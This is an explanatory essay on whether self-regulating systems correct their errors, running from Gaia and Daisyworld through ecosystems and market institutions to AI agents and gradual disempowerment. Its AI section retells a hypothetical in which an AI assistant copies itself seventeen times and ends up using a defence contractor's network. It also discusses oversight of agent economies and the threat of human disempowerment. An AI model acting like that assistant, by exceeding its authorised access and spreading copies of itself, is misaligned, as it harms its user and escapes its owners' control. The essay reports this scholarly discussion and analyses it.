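Lovelock and Margulis's main evidence was the composition of the air. Methane and oxygen react, and a molecule of methane lasts only about seven years in the atmosphere, so both gases are present only because organisms keep replacing them. This shows that life strongly influences the atmosphere, but not that the influence benefits life. Lovelock and Margulis went further and looked for the purpose of each gas. They suggested, for example, that organisms make just enough ammonia to stop rain from becoming too acidic. They also thought the Earth must have "a system able to sense the trend" towards bad conditions and oppose it.

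The geologist James Kirchner later separated weaker and stronger versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, interactions between life and its surroundings have some stabilising effect, while in the strong version they are the main thing that keeps the climate stable. Lovelock gave up the idea that organisms hold conditions constant for their own benefit, writing in 1995 that the hypothesis "so stated is wrong" (quoted in Kirchner 2003, *The Gaia Hypothesis*). He still held that regulation emerges from living things and the planet acting on each other.

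### A planet with two kinds of daisy

Early critics objected that organisms would need foresight to regulate a planet. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, replied with a model of an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, where the only living things are black daisies and white daisies. Each kind covers a fraction *a* of the planet, which changes at the rate

*a*(*x*β − γ).

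Here *x* is the fraction of the planet that is still bare, γ is the death rate, which is 0.3, and β is the growth rate. Growth depends only on the local temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)²

Daisies grow fastest at 22.5 degrees and not at all below 5 or above 40.

The daisies affect the temperature through albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Black daisies reflect 25 percent, bare ground 50 percent and white daisies 75 percent. The planet's albedo *A* is the average of these, weighted by area, and its temperature *T*<sub>e</sub> settles where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

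*SL*(1 − *A*) = σ(*T*<sub>e</sub> + 273)⁴

*S* is a standard amount of sunlight (917 watts per square metre), *L* is the strength of the sunlight relative to that standard, and σ is a physical constant. A patch with albedo *A*<sub>i</sub> is 20(*A* − *A*<sub>i</sub>) degrees warmer than the planet, so black patches are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones.

A kind of daisy covers a steady area when *x*β = γ. Black and white daisies compete for the same bare ground, so if both survive, they must grow at the same rate. Their patches differ by 10 degrees, so the rates match only if one is 5 degrees below the ideal temperature and the other 5 degrees above it. The white patches therefore settle at 17.5 degrees and the black ones at 27.5. The growth rate is then 0.918, and daisies cover 67 percent of the planet however strong the sunlight is.

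If the sun gets brighter, the black daisies become too hot and grow more slowly, while the white ones get closer to their ideal temperature and grow faster. White daisies take over ground from black ones, so the planet reflects more light and cools until both kinds are back at their old temperatures.

| Strength of sunlight | Temperature without life | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies' share of the planet | White daisies' share |
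|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

*Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), a review of work on the model, reports that both kinds of daisy survive while sunlight is between 0.75 and 1.38 times the standard. As sunlight increases over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 6 degrees to 52, but the planet with daisies cools slightly because white daisies cover more and more of it. The target temperature comes from the temperature at which daisies grow best, and nothing on Daisyworld senses the planet's temperature or stores a setting for it.

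The regulation fails abruptly. When sunlight exceeds 1.38, only white daisies are left, and by the same equations they still cover 64 percent of the planet at about 1.56. A slight further increase kills them all, and the temperature jumps from about 31 degrees to 62. They can return only when sunlight falls to about 1.22, because a few daisies can't cool a bare planet.

### What the daisies take for granted

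Watson and Lovelock warned that their model describes a fictional world. In its main version, a white daisy cools its own patch and the planet at the same time, so what helps the daisy also helps regulate the climate. Wood and colleagues call this a special case that is uncommon in nature. A microbe that releases a greenhouse gas, for example, warms its neighbours as much as itself and gains no advantage over them.

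Watson and Lovelock also tried breaking the link by assuming that white clouds form above black daisies, so that both kinds cool the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature fairly steady, below their ideal. This works because too much cooling slows their growth, which thins the clouds.

For the two kinds of daisy to regulate the planet together, heat must also spread between patches at a moderate rate. If it spreads perfectly, black and white patches have the same temperature, and if it doesn't spread at all, they can't influence each other.

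The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins raised the problem of cheats. A daisy that made no pigment would save energy and still benefit from the climate that the others maintained. In 1992 Lovelock added grey daisies that grew faster than the others, and they did little harm because they flourished only when the temperature was already good. But in 1991 another modeller, Keeling, had added a plant as dark as the black daisies that grew best at 33 degrees. It displaced the black daisies and heated the planet until the white ones died, and eventually everything died.

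In 1998 Robertson and Robinson let simulated daisies adapt to whatever temperature they encountered, and regulation weakened. Lenton and Lovelock replied that real organisms can't adapt without limit, and regulation returned when they added a limit. In a later simulation by Wood and colleagues, both colour and preferred temperature could evolve. Cheats spread until the population collapsed. Patches that happened to have no cheats then recolonised the planet, and the cycle started again.

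Daisyworld shows that regulation is possible without foresight. Whether real organisms regulate their surroundings depends on how they happen to change them, and whether those changes help or harm the organisms.

### Selection without offspring

Dawkins and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle had a deeper objection to the original hypothesis. If the Earth is well regulated because regulation is good for life, something must have selected for that regulation. But the Earth has no rivals and no offspring, so selection can't improve it.

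The Daisyworld model only partly answers the objection that a self-regulating biosphere would require selection among planets. In the model, regulation is a side effect of ordinary competition between daisies, so no such selection is needed. But then it seems to be luck that the side effects on Earth turned out to be helpful.

Doolittle later became more sympathetic. In 2014 he argued that selection can act on things that survive but don't reproduce. Suppose life starts on 1,000 planets, and on 100 of them it happens to stabilise the climate. Life on those 100 has an 80 percent chance of surviving each billion years, and life on the other 900 has a 10 percent chance. After three billion years, about 51 of the stable biospheres and about one of the others are left. Nearly all the survivors regulate their climates, though none has reproduced.

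Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia*, simulated biospheres that could gain helpful traits by chance as they aged. These survived better than biospheres whose survival depended only on luck. Adding feedback from the environment helped in some cases and hindered in others.

Selection by survival explains less than it seems to, because observers can only live where life has lasted. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) therefore treats Gaia, if it arose by such selection, as partly an observer effect. In the example above, people on one of the 52 surviving planets would see three billion years of success and none of the 948 failures. The Earth's long record is likewise poor evidence that regulation is reliable. Some astrobiologists suspect that most life dies out before it can stabilise its planet's climate, a hypothesis called the "Gaian bottleneck"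 (reported in Cowing 2025, *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias*).

A second reply, sequential selection, needs only one planet because the trials happen one after another. Some combinations of life and environment undermine themselves, which leads to extinctions and a new combination, while others last. Suppose only one new combination in ten is stable, and stable ones last 500 million years on average while the rest last 10 million. For every 500 million years in a stable state, the planet spends 90 million in unstable ones, so it is stable about 85 percent of the time. But this works only if some life survives each failure, and nothing in the argument guarantees that.

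Biologists still disagree about whether either process counts as Darwinian. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), both proponents of Gaia, think the question is unimportant. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, they argue that a theory of the planet has to be consistent with natural selection but doesn't have to follow from it, just as weather forecasters don't derive the weather from quantum mechanics. Their argument removes the objection in principle, but leaves open how much regulation life provides. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, describe evolution's average long-term effect on the Earth's habitability as "extremely uncertain".

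### When life makes things worse

The palaeontologist Peter Ward argued the opposite of the Gaia hypothesis in his 2009 book *The Medea Hypothesis*, named after the woman in Greek myth who killed her own children. He claimed that life tends to destroy the conditions it depends on, and that microbes played a part in most of the great extinctions.

One of the main cases is the Great Oxidation, about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen made by bacteria began to build up in the air. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It also destroys methane, which may have been keeping the planet warm under a faint Sun. Glaciers spread at around the same time, possibly as far as the tropics.

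Geologists dispute several steps in this story. Some of the glacial deposits may be older than the lasting rise in oxygen, and nobody has directly measured how much methane the air contained. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died either, because they left few fossils. Descendants of microbes that could not tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. Oxygen later made large animals possible, so whether the event was a disaster depends on the organism.

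Another case is the pair of "snowball Earth" glaciations between about 717 and 635 million years ago, when ice reached the equator. Ward attributes them to organisms removing too much carbon dioxide from the air. Many geologists give more weight to the break-up of a supercontinent, the weathering of fresh volcanic rock and other causes. The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, killed most marine species. Bacteria in oxygen-starved seas may have released poisonous hydrogen sulphide, but most researchers think huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia started the crisis.

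Kirchner found better-documented examples in recent climate history. Bubbles and particles in Antarctic ice show that carbon dioxide, methane and a sulphur compound from plankton all changed in ways that made warm periods warmer and cold periods colder. Organisms help to produce all three. By 2003, human emissions had raised carbon dioxide in the air by about 35 percent, but Kirchner calculated that plants' response had shifted the exchange of carbon between the air and life on land by only about 2 percent. Even this small shift absorbs a good deal of what people emit, which slows the rise in carbon dioxide but doesn't stop it.

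Some defenders of Gaia accept that Ward's disasters happened but deny that they count against the hypothesis. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, regard periods of breakdown as part of the process by which regulation arises, as sequential selection would suggest. The trouble is that stable and unstable periods then both fit the theory. Arthur and Nicholson propose testing it by looking for life on planets that would be too hot or too cold without it, but astronomers can't do this yet.

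### A thermostat made of rock

The best-understood stabiliser of the Earth's climate can work without any life. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes slightly acidic. It slowly dissolves silicate rocks such as granite and basalt, and rivers carry the dissolved material to the sea, where it forms limestone. In simplified form:

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

The Earth's moving plates drag some of the limestone deep underground, where heat releases the carbon dioxide, and volcanoes return it to the air.

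The cycle stabilizes the climate because rocks dissolve faster when it is warmer and wetter, and this weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air. Volcanoes release about 7.5 trillion moles of carbon dioxide a year, and over long periods weathering removes about as much. If the planet warms and weathering speeds up by 40 percent, it removes 10.5 trillion moles a year, 3 trillion more than volcanoes supply. Carbon dioxide then declines and the planet cools until the two flows match again. If ice covers the land, weathering nearly stops and volcanic carbon dioxide builds up until the ice melts. This is the leading explanation of how the snowball glaciations ended.

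Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues tested whether this could have been enough on its own. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) simulates a lifeless Earth over 4.5 billion years, linking its core, mantle, oceans and air. Sunlight rose from 943 to 1,370 watts per square metre, but the average surface temperature stayed between about 12 and 24 degrees Celsius. Of the 19 properties the researchers compared with those of pre-industrial Earth, 17 matched within measurement error. The simulated air had almost no oxygen.

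The result shows that a planet could stay habitable without life, not that the Earth did. The researchers tuned the model to reach the Earth's actual temperature, partly by adjusting the clouds, which cover 8 percent of the simulated planet and about 67 percent of the real one. They also assumed that limestone forms easily in an ocean without shells or plankton, which is uncertain. The study still weakens the strong version of Gaia, because a steady climate is no longer good evidence that life was steadying it. The weak version remains possible, since organisms may have sped up the cycle or improved it.

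### Why complex ecosystems might be fragile

Forests, lakes and reefs are better evidence than planets in one respect, because there are many of them and biologists can watch them fail. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed that having more species doesn't necessarily make an ecosystem more stable, although ecologists had long assumed it did.

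May imagined *S* species at a steady state. Each would return from a small disturbance at a rate of 1 if it were alone. Any one species affects another with probability *C*, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. When *S* is large, the whole system almost certainly returns to its steady state if

*s*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1.

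With 100 species and a 10 percent chance of an effect, *SC* is 10, and the system is stable only if *s* is below about 0.32. With 400 species the limit falls to 0.16. Adding species or connections therefore makes a randomly assembled system less stable unless the effects get weaker.

Real ecosystems aren't random. If every link joins a predator and its prey, more prey leads to more predators, which reduces the prey again. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that this multiplies the limit by about 2.75, to roughly 0.87 in the example with 100 species. May's result therefore shows that the stability of species-rich ecosystems must come from how their species are connected, not that these ecosystems are fragile. It also shows that having many interacting parts isn't enough to make a system self-correcting. May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England later applied similar reasoning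 to banks, which can spread losses to one another through loans.

### Recovery and collapse

Ecosystems often recover once people stop damaging them. Lake Washington, in Seattle, received treated sewage for decades, and by the early 1960s its water was cloudy with algae. The region diverted the sewage between 1963 and 1968, and by the mid-1970s the lake was clear. In 2009 Holly Jones and Oswald Schmitz reviewed 240 studies of ecosystems after disturbances such as logging, oil spills and trawling. Everything the researchers measured had recovered in 83 studies, some of it had in 90, and none of it had in 67. Some of the ecosystems in those 67 studies may have needed more time.

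Jamaica's coral reefs did not recover after a disease killed nearly all of their *Diadema* sea urchins in 1983. People had already caught most of the fish that eat seaweed, but the reefs had looked healthy for years because the urchins ate it instead. Without the urchins, seaweed spread over the reefs, and coral cover fell from about 50 percent in the late 1970s to less than 5 percent in the early 1990s. The loss of the fish had removed the reefs' spare capacity to correct themselves long before anyone could see a change in the coral.

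Some collapses are hard to reverse, as on Daisyworld. Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, lost its underwater plants around 1970 as phosphorus from sewage and farms built up. The plants had kept the water clear by holding down the mud. Without them the water stayed cloudy, and new plants couldn't get enough light. The plants came back in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

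Ecologists disagree about how common such tipping points are. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues examined 36 earlier reviews covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change, and rarely found a clear threshold. Damage usually grew with the pressure, without a sudden jump. That makes collapse less likely in a typical case, but it means people can't count on a threshold to define the safe limit.

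### What these systems keep steady

In the Daisyworld model, the planet stays near the daisies' ideal temperature while the share of its surface covered by black daisies falls from 55 percent to 10. Their decline corrects the temperature but does not benefit them.

If the Earth regulates its climate, it does so only within a very broad range. Life has lasted more than three billion years through climates as different as ice at the equator and forests near the poles, although most species have died out. Rock weathering would eventually remove the carbon dioxide that people are adding, but people now emit more than a hundred times as much as volcanoes do. At the normal volcanic rate, replacing the carbon in the air and oceans takes about 400,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed. A correction that slow would keep the planet habitable, but it would not help people whose farms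 and cities depend on the present climate.

Corals built reefs before the end-Permian extinction, as they do now. But the older kinds all died out, and several million years passed before a new group began building reefs.

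## The readable rules and records under a market

Markets depend on documents, unlike the weathering of rocks, which steadies the climate without any organism having to read anything. A baker can borrow money, order flour or sell the bakery because people have written down who owns what, who owes what and what each side promised, in forms that a stranger can check. If markets correct errors only with the help of such documents, they are weaker evidence that an incomprehensible economy could correct its errors.

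### Titles and contracts

When an owner uses a building poorly, a buyer with a better use for it can offer more than it is worth to the owner. The sale corrects the error, but only if the buyer can find out who owns the building.

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued in *The Mystery of Capital* (2000) that most people in poor countries can't prove what they own. When his team tried to register a one-person garment workshop in Lima legally, it took 289 days and cost $1,231, or 31 times the monthly minimum wage. Most poor families therefore built houses and ran businesses without papers. De Soto estimated that they held $9.3 trillion of real estate this way. Their neighbours usually knew who owned what. When de Soto walked through rice fields in Bali, a different dog barked each time he crossed a boundary he couldn't see. But a bank in the city can't rely on this local knowledge,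 so it won't lend against the land.

Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky tested this in a suburb of Buenos Aires, where squatters had occupied land in 1981. Some later received titles and others didn't, because some of the original owners fought the transfer in court. Galiani and Schargrodsky reported in 2010 that families with titles had better houses and kept their children in school longer. But these families borrowed hardly any more than their neighbours without titles, so titles helped mostly in ways other than the access to credit that de Soto emphasised.

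In *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor describes how lawyers combine contracts, which deal with broken promises, with property, company, trust and bankruptcy law to turn ordinary things into assets that investors will pay for. For example, a lender who takes a bakery's oven as security gets paid from its sale before the flour supplier does. A supplier that can't find out about the lender's claim may deliver more flour on credit than the bakery can pay for, so many countries keep public registers of such claims.

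Pistor is mainly interested in who benefits. Lawyers can read the code and rich clients can pay them to write it, so owners of capital get protections that other people may not notice until a company fails. A tenant or an employee may not be able to understand a contract that affects them, even if it is clear to the people who wrote it.

### Accounts, grades and bankruptcy

Investors who can't inspect a company rely on its accounts and on the auditors who check them. For years the German payments company Wirecard overstated its profits. Journalists at the *Financial Times* raised doubts, but its auditor, EY, kept approving the accounts, and in February 2019 the German regulator banned new bets against the shares for two months. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the latest accounts because no one could find €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to have in two Philippine banks. Once investors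 had a reliable record, they corrected the share price from about €100 to less than €2 within two weeks.

Standard grades let people trade goods they haven't seen. Suppose clean wheat is worth $1.00 a bushel and dirty wheat 80 cents, and half of the wheat is dirty. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about 90 cents for either. A farmer who spends 5 cents a bushel on cleaning gets no higher price, so farmers stop cleaning and the price drops to 80 cents. If an inspector grades the wheat, cleaning still costs 5 cents a bushel but raises the price the farmer gets by 20 cents.

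The Chicago Board of Trade began to define grades in 1856. Warehouses could then pour many farmers' wheat into one bin and issue receipts for bushels of a given grade. Traders bought and sold these receipts like money. Warehouse owners soon learned to mix in poor grain until a bin barely met its grade, and in 1871 Illinois took over the inspections. Grades also lump together things that differ, a fault Hayek found in statistics. Traders accept this because they lose less by ignoring small differences than by inspecting every sack.

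Bankruptcy law governs how firms fail, and so how selection works on them. Suppose a bakery owes $40,000 to each of three lenders. It is worth $100,000 as a working business, but its equipment would fetch only $60,000 if sold piece by piece. Each lender wants to seize the equipment before the others do, and if they all try, the bakery closes and they get $60,000 between them. A bankruptcy court stops the seizures, lists the debts and ranks them. It can then sell the bakery whole for $100,000.

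The opposite error is to keep a hopeless firm open. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap estimated in 2008 that about 30 percent of large listed Japanese firms outside finance had survived into the early 2000s on cheap credit from their banks, which often didn't want to admit that the loans had gone bad. Healthier rivals in the same industries invested less and hired fewer people.

### Merchants without a state

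A believer in spontaneous order can answer that people were trading long before governments kept registers. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) makes the best-known case, using the medieval Champagne fairs in France. Merchants came from all over Europe, and no government could punish a cheat who had gone home.

In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If people in the community know how everyone has behaved, they can punish a cheat even if the victim never meets the cheat again. But if traders always meet new partners and know nothing about their past, all of them cheat every time.

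Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who has no power to force anyone to pay. Before a trade, each side can pay to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid fine. A cheated trader can complain only if they asked before the trade. The judge fines the cheat and permanently records the fine if it goes unpaid. Other traders then refuse to deal with that person.

In one of their numerical examples of these incentives, asking the judge costs 0.5, complaining costs 1, and cheating an honest partner earns 3. Half of any fine is lost in moving wealth between distant places, so when a cheat pays 2, the victim receives 1. Traders value each future trade at 80 percent of the one before it.

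- Cheating earns 2 more than honesty and leads to a fine of 2, so there is no gain in it.
- The victim receives 1, which just covers the cost of complaining.
- A cheat who refuses to pay loses all later trades. Each would have earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so together they are worth 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 2, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile.

If traders valued each future trade at only 70 percent of the last, the lost trades would be worth about 1.2. Cheats would refuse to pay, victims would stop complaining, and honest trade would collapse.

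Historians have challenged the example. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. In a column that Naked Capitalism (2015) reposted, Ogilvie writes that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges.

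A better-documented case is New York's diamond trade, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in 1992. Dealers there settled disputes before their own arbitrators and seldom went to court. If a dealer didn't pay what the arbitrators ordered, the dealers' club posted a notice in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries.

So order can grow without a state, but in the model and in the diamond trade it depended on a record of who had failed to pay. The record was so simple that a merchant could use it without knowing anything about a partner's business, or even what the dispute had been about.

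### Five seconds in May 2010

Trading rules can also correct an error before anyone knows its cause. In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Every minute, the program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading by others increased.

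High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. According to MacKenzie's *The Five-Second Pause*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. By 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

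At that moment the exchange's computers stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. They were programmed to do so when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and move the price by more than 6 points, or about half a percent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning, and the price began to rise.

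The selling program was still running and continued until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This suggests that buyers had come back, rather than that the selling had run out. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, told Congress that share prices had kept falling after the pause because the stock market had no similar mechanism. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. A single event can't show what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is hard to explain as a coincidence.

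Meanwhile, some shares traded at absurd prices. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent, and the auction house Sotheby's jumped from about $33 to $99,999.99. Dealers who had to quote prices at all times had entered these figures as placeholders, never expecting to trade at them. When the real offers were gone, automatic orders went through at the placeholder prices.

The exchanges' rules let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. Schapiro (2010) told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that after the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $17 lost $23.

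The rules were public, but the 60 percent threshold was new. The final report, in a passage reproduced by TraderPlanet, records traders' complaints that the process was not transparent and warns that uncertainty about cancellations can make people less willing to trade. People who buy at a ridiculously low price help to correct it, and they are less likely to buy if officials might cancel the trade that evening.

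Finding out what had happened took much longer. Five days after the crash, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, could not point to a single cause. Investigators had more than 17 million trades to examine from one hour alone. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reports that trading data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". The full findings came out on September 30. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day which he meant to cancel. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

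Regulators acted before they knew what had caused the May 2010 flash crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

A badly chosen rule of this kind can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China began to halt its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and to close them for the day after a 7 percent fall. On January 7, investors rushed to sell for fear that a halt would stop them, and the markets closed after less than half an hour. China suspended the rule that night. The rule's trigger was clear, but its designers had misjudged how people would react.

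### Securities that nobody could price

In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, the missing information was inside the products. Banks had combined thousands of home loans into pools and sold slices of each pool to investors. They then gathered the middle slices of many pools into a new security, a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and sliced that too. Suppose a pool's lowest slice takes the first 5 percent of losses, its middle slice takes the next 5 percent, and its top slice takes the rest. If every pool does equally badly and the CDO's top slice loses nothing until the CDO has lost 30 percent of its value, that top slice starts losing money once each pool has lost more than 6.5 percent.

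| Losses on the home loans | Middle slice of a pool loses | Top slice of the CDO loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.5% | 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

If an investor estimates the losses at 5 percent and they turn out to be 10, the investor will have valued the top slice at its full price when it is worth nothing. Real securities were more complicated, but they were just as sensitive to errors in the loss estimate. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England calculated in 2009 that an investor would have to read more than a billion pages to get through all the documents behind a CDO made from other CDOs.

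Investors relied on credit ratings instead. Moody's, a major rating agency, later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it had become "impossible to value certain assets fairly". Lenders didn't know which banks held the worst securities, so they became reluctant to lend to any bank. In October 2008 Congress authorized the US Treasury to buy such assets. The Treasury dropped the plan a month later and put money into the banks directly, partly because the assets were hard to price.

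The prices were probably wrong in both directions. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that top-rated ordinary mortgage securities, as opposed to CDOs, had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013. Many had sold for far less than such small losses justified, because frightened buyers couldn't tell the good ones from the bad.

The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue that opacity is often useful. People accept a banknote without investigating the bank, and safe debt trades easily because buyers don't investigate it either. If everyone studied each security, those who knew less would be afraid to trade with those who knew more. This explains why the market worked for years, but it also means the market had no way to correct small errors. Few people had a reason to investigate until the losses were large, and by then the documents were too complicated to investigate quickly.

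A lawyer could have read each home loan contract in an hour, but a product made from readable contracts may not be readable itself.

### Identity and liability for AI agents

AI agents that trade, hire and sign contracts would need similar rules. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that existing rules assume everyone can identify the parties. People have birth certificates and identity documents, and an American company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, but AI agents have no equivalent.

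*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

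Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each action to a person or company that has to answer for it. Thick identity distinguishes one agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

The simplest liability rule would make a registered owner responsible for everything an agent does. Hadfield and Koh see a problem with this, because courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to go and make a million dollars can't foresee much of what it will do. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does companies, with their own money that a court could seize.

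Arbel and colleagues combine these ideas in an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so a victim could always find the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to control their subordinates carefully, because corporations that let badly behaved agents waste their money would eventually fail. That expectation relies partly on selection, which is slow and works only when others survive the failure.

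Milgrom and colleagues' judge recorded only unpaid fines, and an agent could easily escape such a record by starting again under a new name. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes giving agents permanent identifiers and "verifiable credentials", which are signed digital certificates. A marketplace might certify that a selling agent had delivered its last hundred orders, and a buyer's agent could check the signature, though it would still have to trust the marketplace. Some benefits would require proof that a unique human was behind the account, to stop one person from posing as thousands.

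They also propose three layers of oversight. Automated monitors would watch for fraud, automated judges could temporarily freeze an account, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. All three would depend on records that nobody could alter. Like the five-second pause, a freeze could work before anyone understood the problem. The experts would then have the same task as the investigators in 2010, but it could be harder because a complete record of an agent's actions may not explain why the agent took them.

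Even a complete register would miss some errors. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of AI agents came to prefer one name over others, although no agent had that preference on its own. Agents that bargain with one another may settle on prices or standard terms in the same way. A customer harmed by those terms would have nobody to sue, even though an owner would have authorised each deal.

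Some of the law already exists. A model American law of 1999, adopted by nearly every state, lets software form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. New European rules treat software as a product and make its producers liable for defects. They apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

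The registers are less advanced. Published web standards cover identifiers and credentials, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that anyone can check a credential without contacting its issuer. But *TessIndex* (August 2026) reports that the agent economy still lacks a shared system for linking a person's instructions to an agent's abilities, payments, reputation and disputes across organisations, and proposes one. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes registering a digital fingerprint of each agent's model, so that any change to the model would cancel its certificate. Under that scheme, agents could earn money only from tasks whose results a computer can check, which would exclude much ordinary work.

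An agent may also keep running after the record of its owner is lost. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that goes on collecting subscriptions in this situation. Fagan would let the first person to take control of such a system own it, and offer bounties for systems that nobody wanted.

### Who has to understand what

Each of these parts requires somebody to understand its rules and somebody to recognise a particular signal, but nobody has to understand the whole economy.

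| Part | Who has to understand the rules | The signal |
|---|---|---|
| Property titles | Buyers, lenders and registrars | Two people claim the same land |
| Contracts | Both sides or their lawyers, and judges | A delivery or payment doesn't arrive |
| Accounts | Accountants and auditors | A bank can't confirm a balance |
| Grades | Inspectors | A load fails inspection |
| Bankruptcy | Lenders and courts | A firm can't pay its debts |
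| Trading halts | The exchange, and traders who may be caught in one | A price moves too far, too fast |
| Registers of AI agents | Owners, courts and whoever keeps the register | An action has no valid certificate |

Software can watch for most of these signals, and already does on stock exchanges. Most people can leave the rules to specialists, as homebuyers leave titles to lawyers. This fails when the specialists don't check, as happened with Wirecard.

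Changing a market's rules requires more knowledge of how it works. To prevent another flash crash, regulators had to learn how a sale of futures had led traders to withdraw from the market for individual shares. They could do this because the exchanges had kept readable records, though these were scattered and in different formats. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of every order in American shares. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash.

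## People as the source of corrective feedback

Auditors can find out that a company's cash is missing, but not whether people want what the company makes. Managers learn that mostly from sales. Governments likewise learn from votes, protests and unpaid taxes what people will put up with.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and states have served people fairly well because companies and governments needed them as workers, buyers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill those roles, an economy might keep correcting its errors while doing less and less for people. They call this loss of human influence gradual disempowerment because it would happen without a sudden takeover.

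### The argument step by step

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems useful in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also can't run without human work and judgement.
3. If AI does more of the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
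4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others.
6. If they all drift, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

AI can replace people without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asked. A company replaces its workers because its rivals have, and a government automates its offices to save money.

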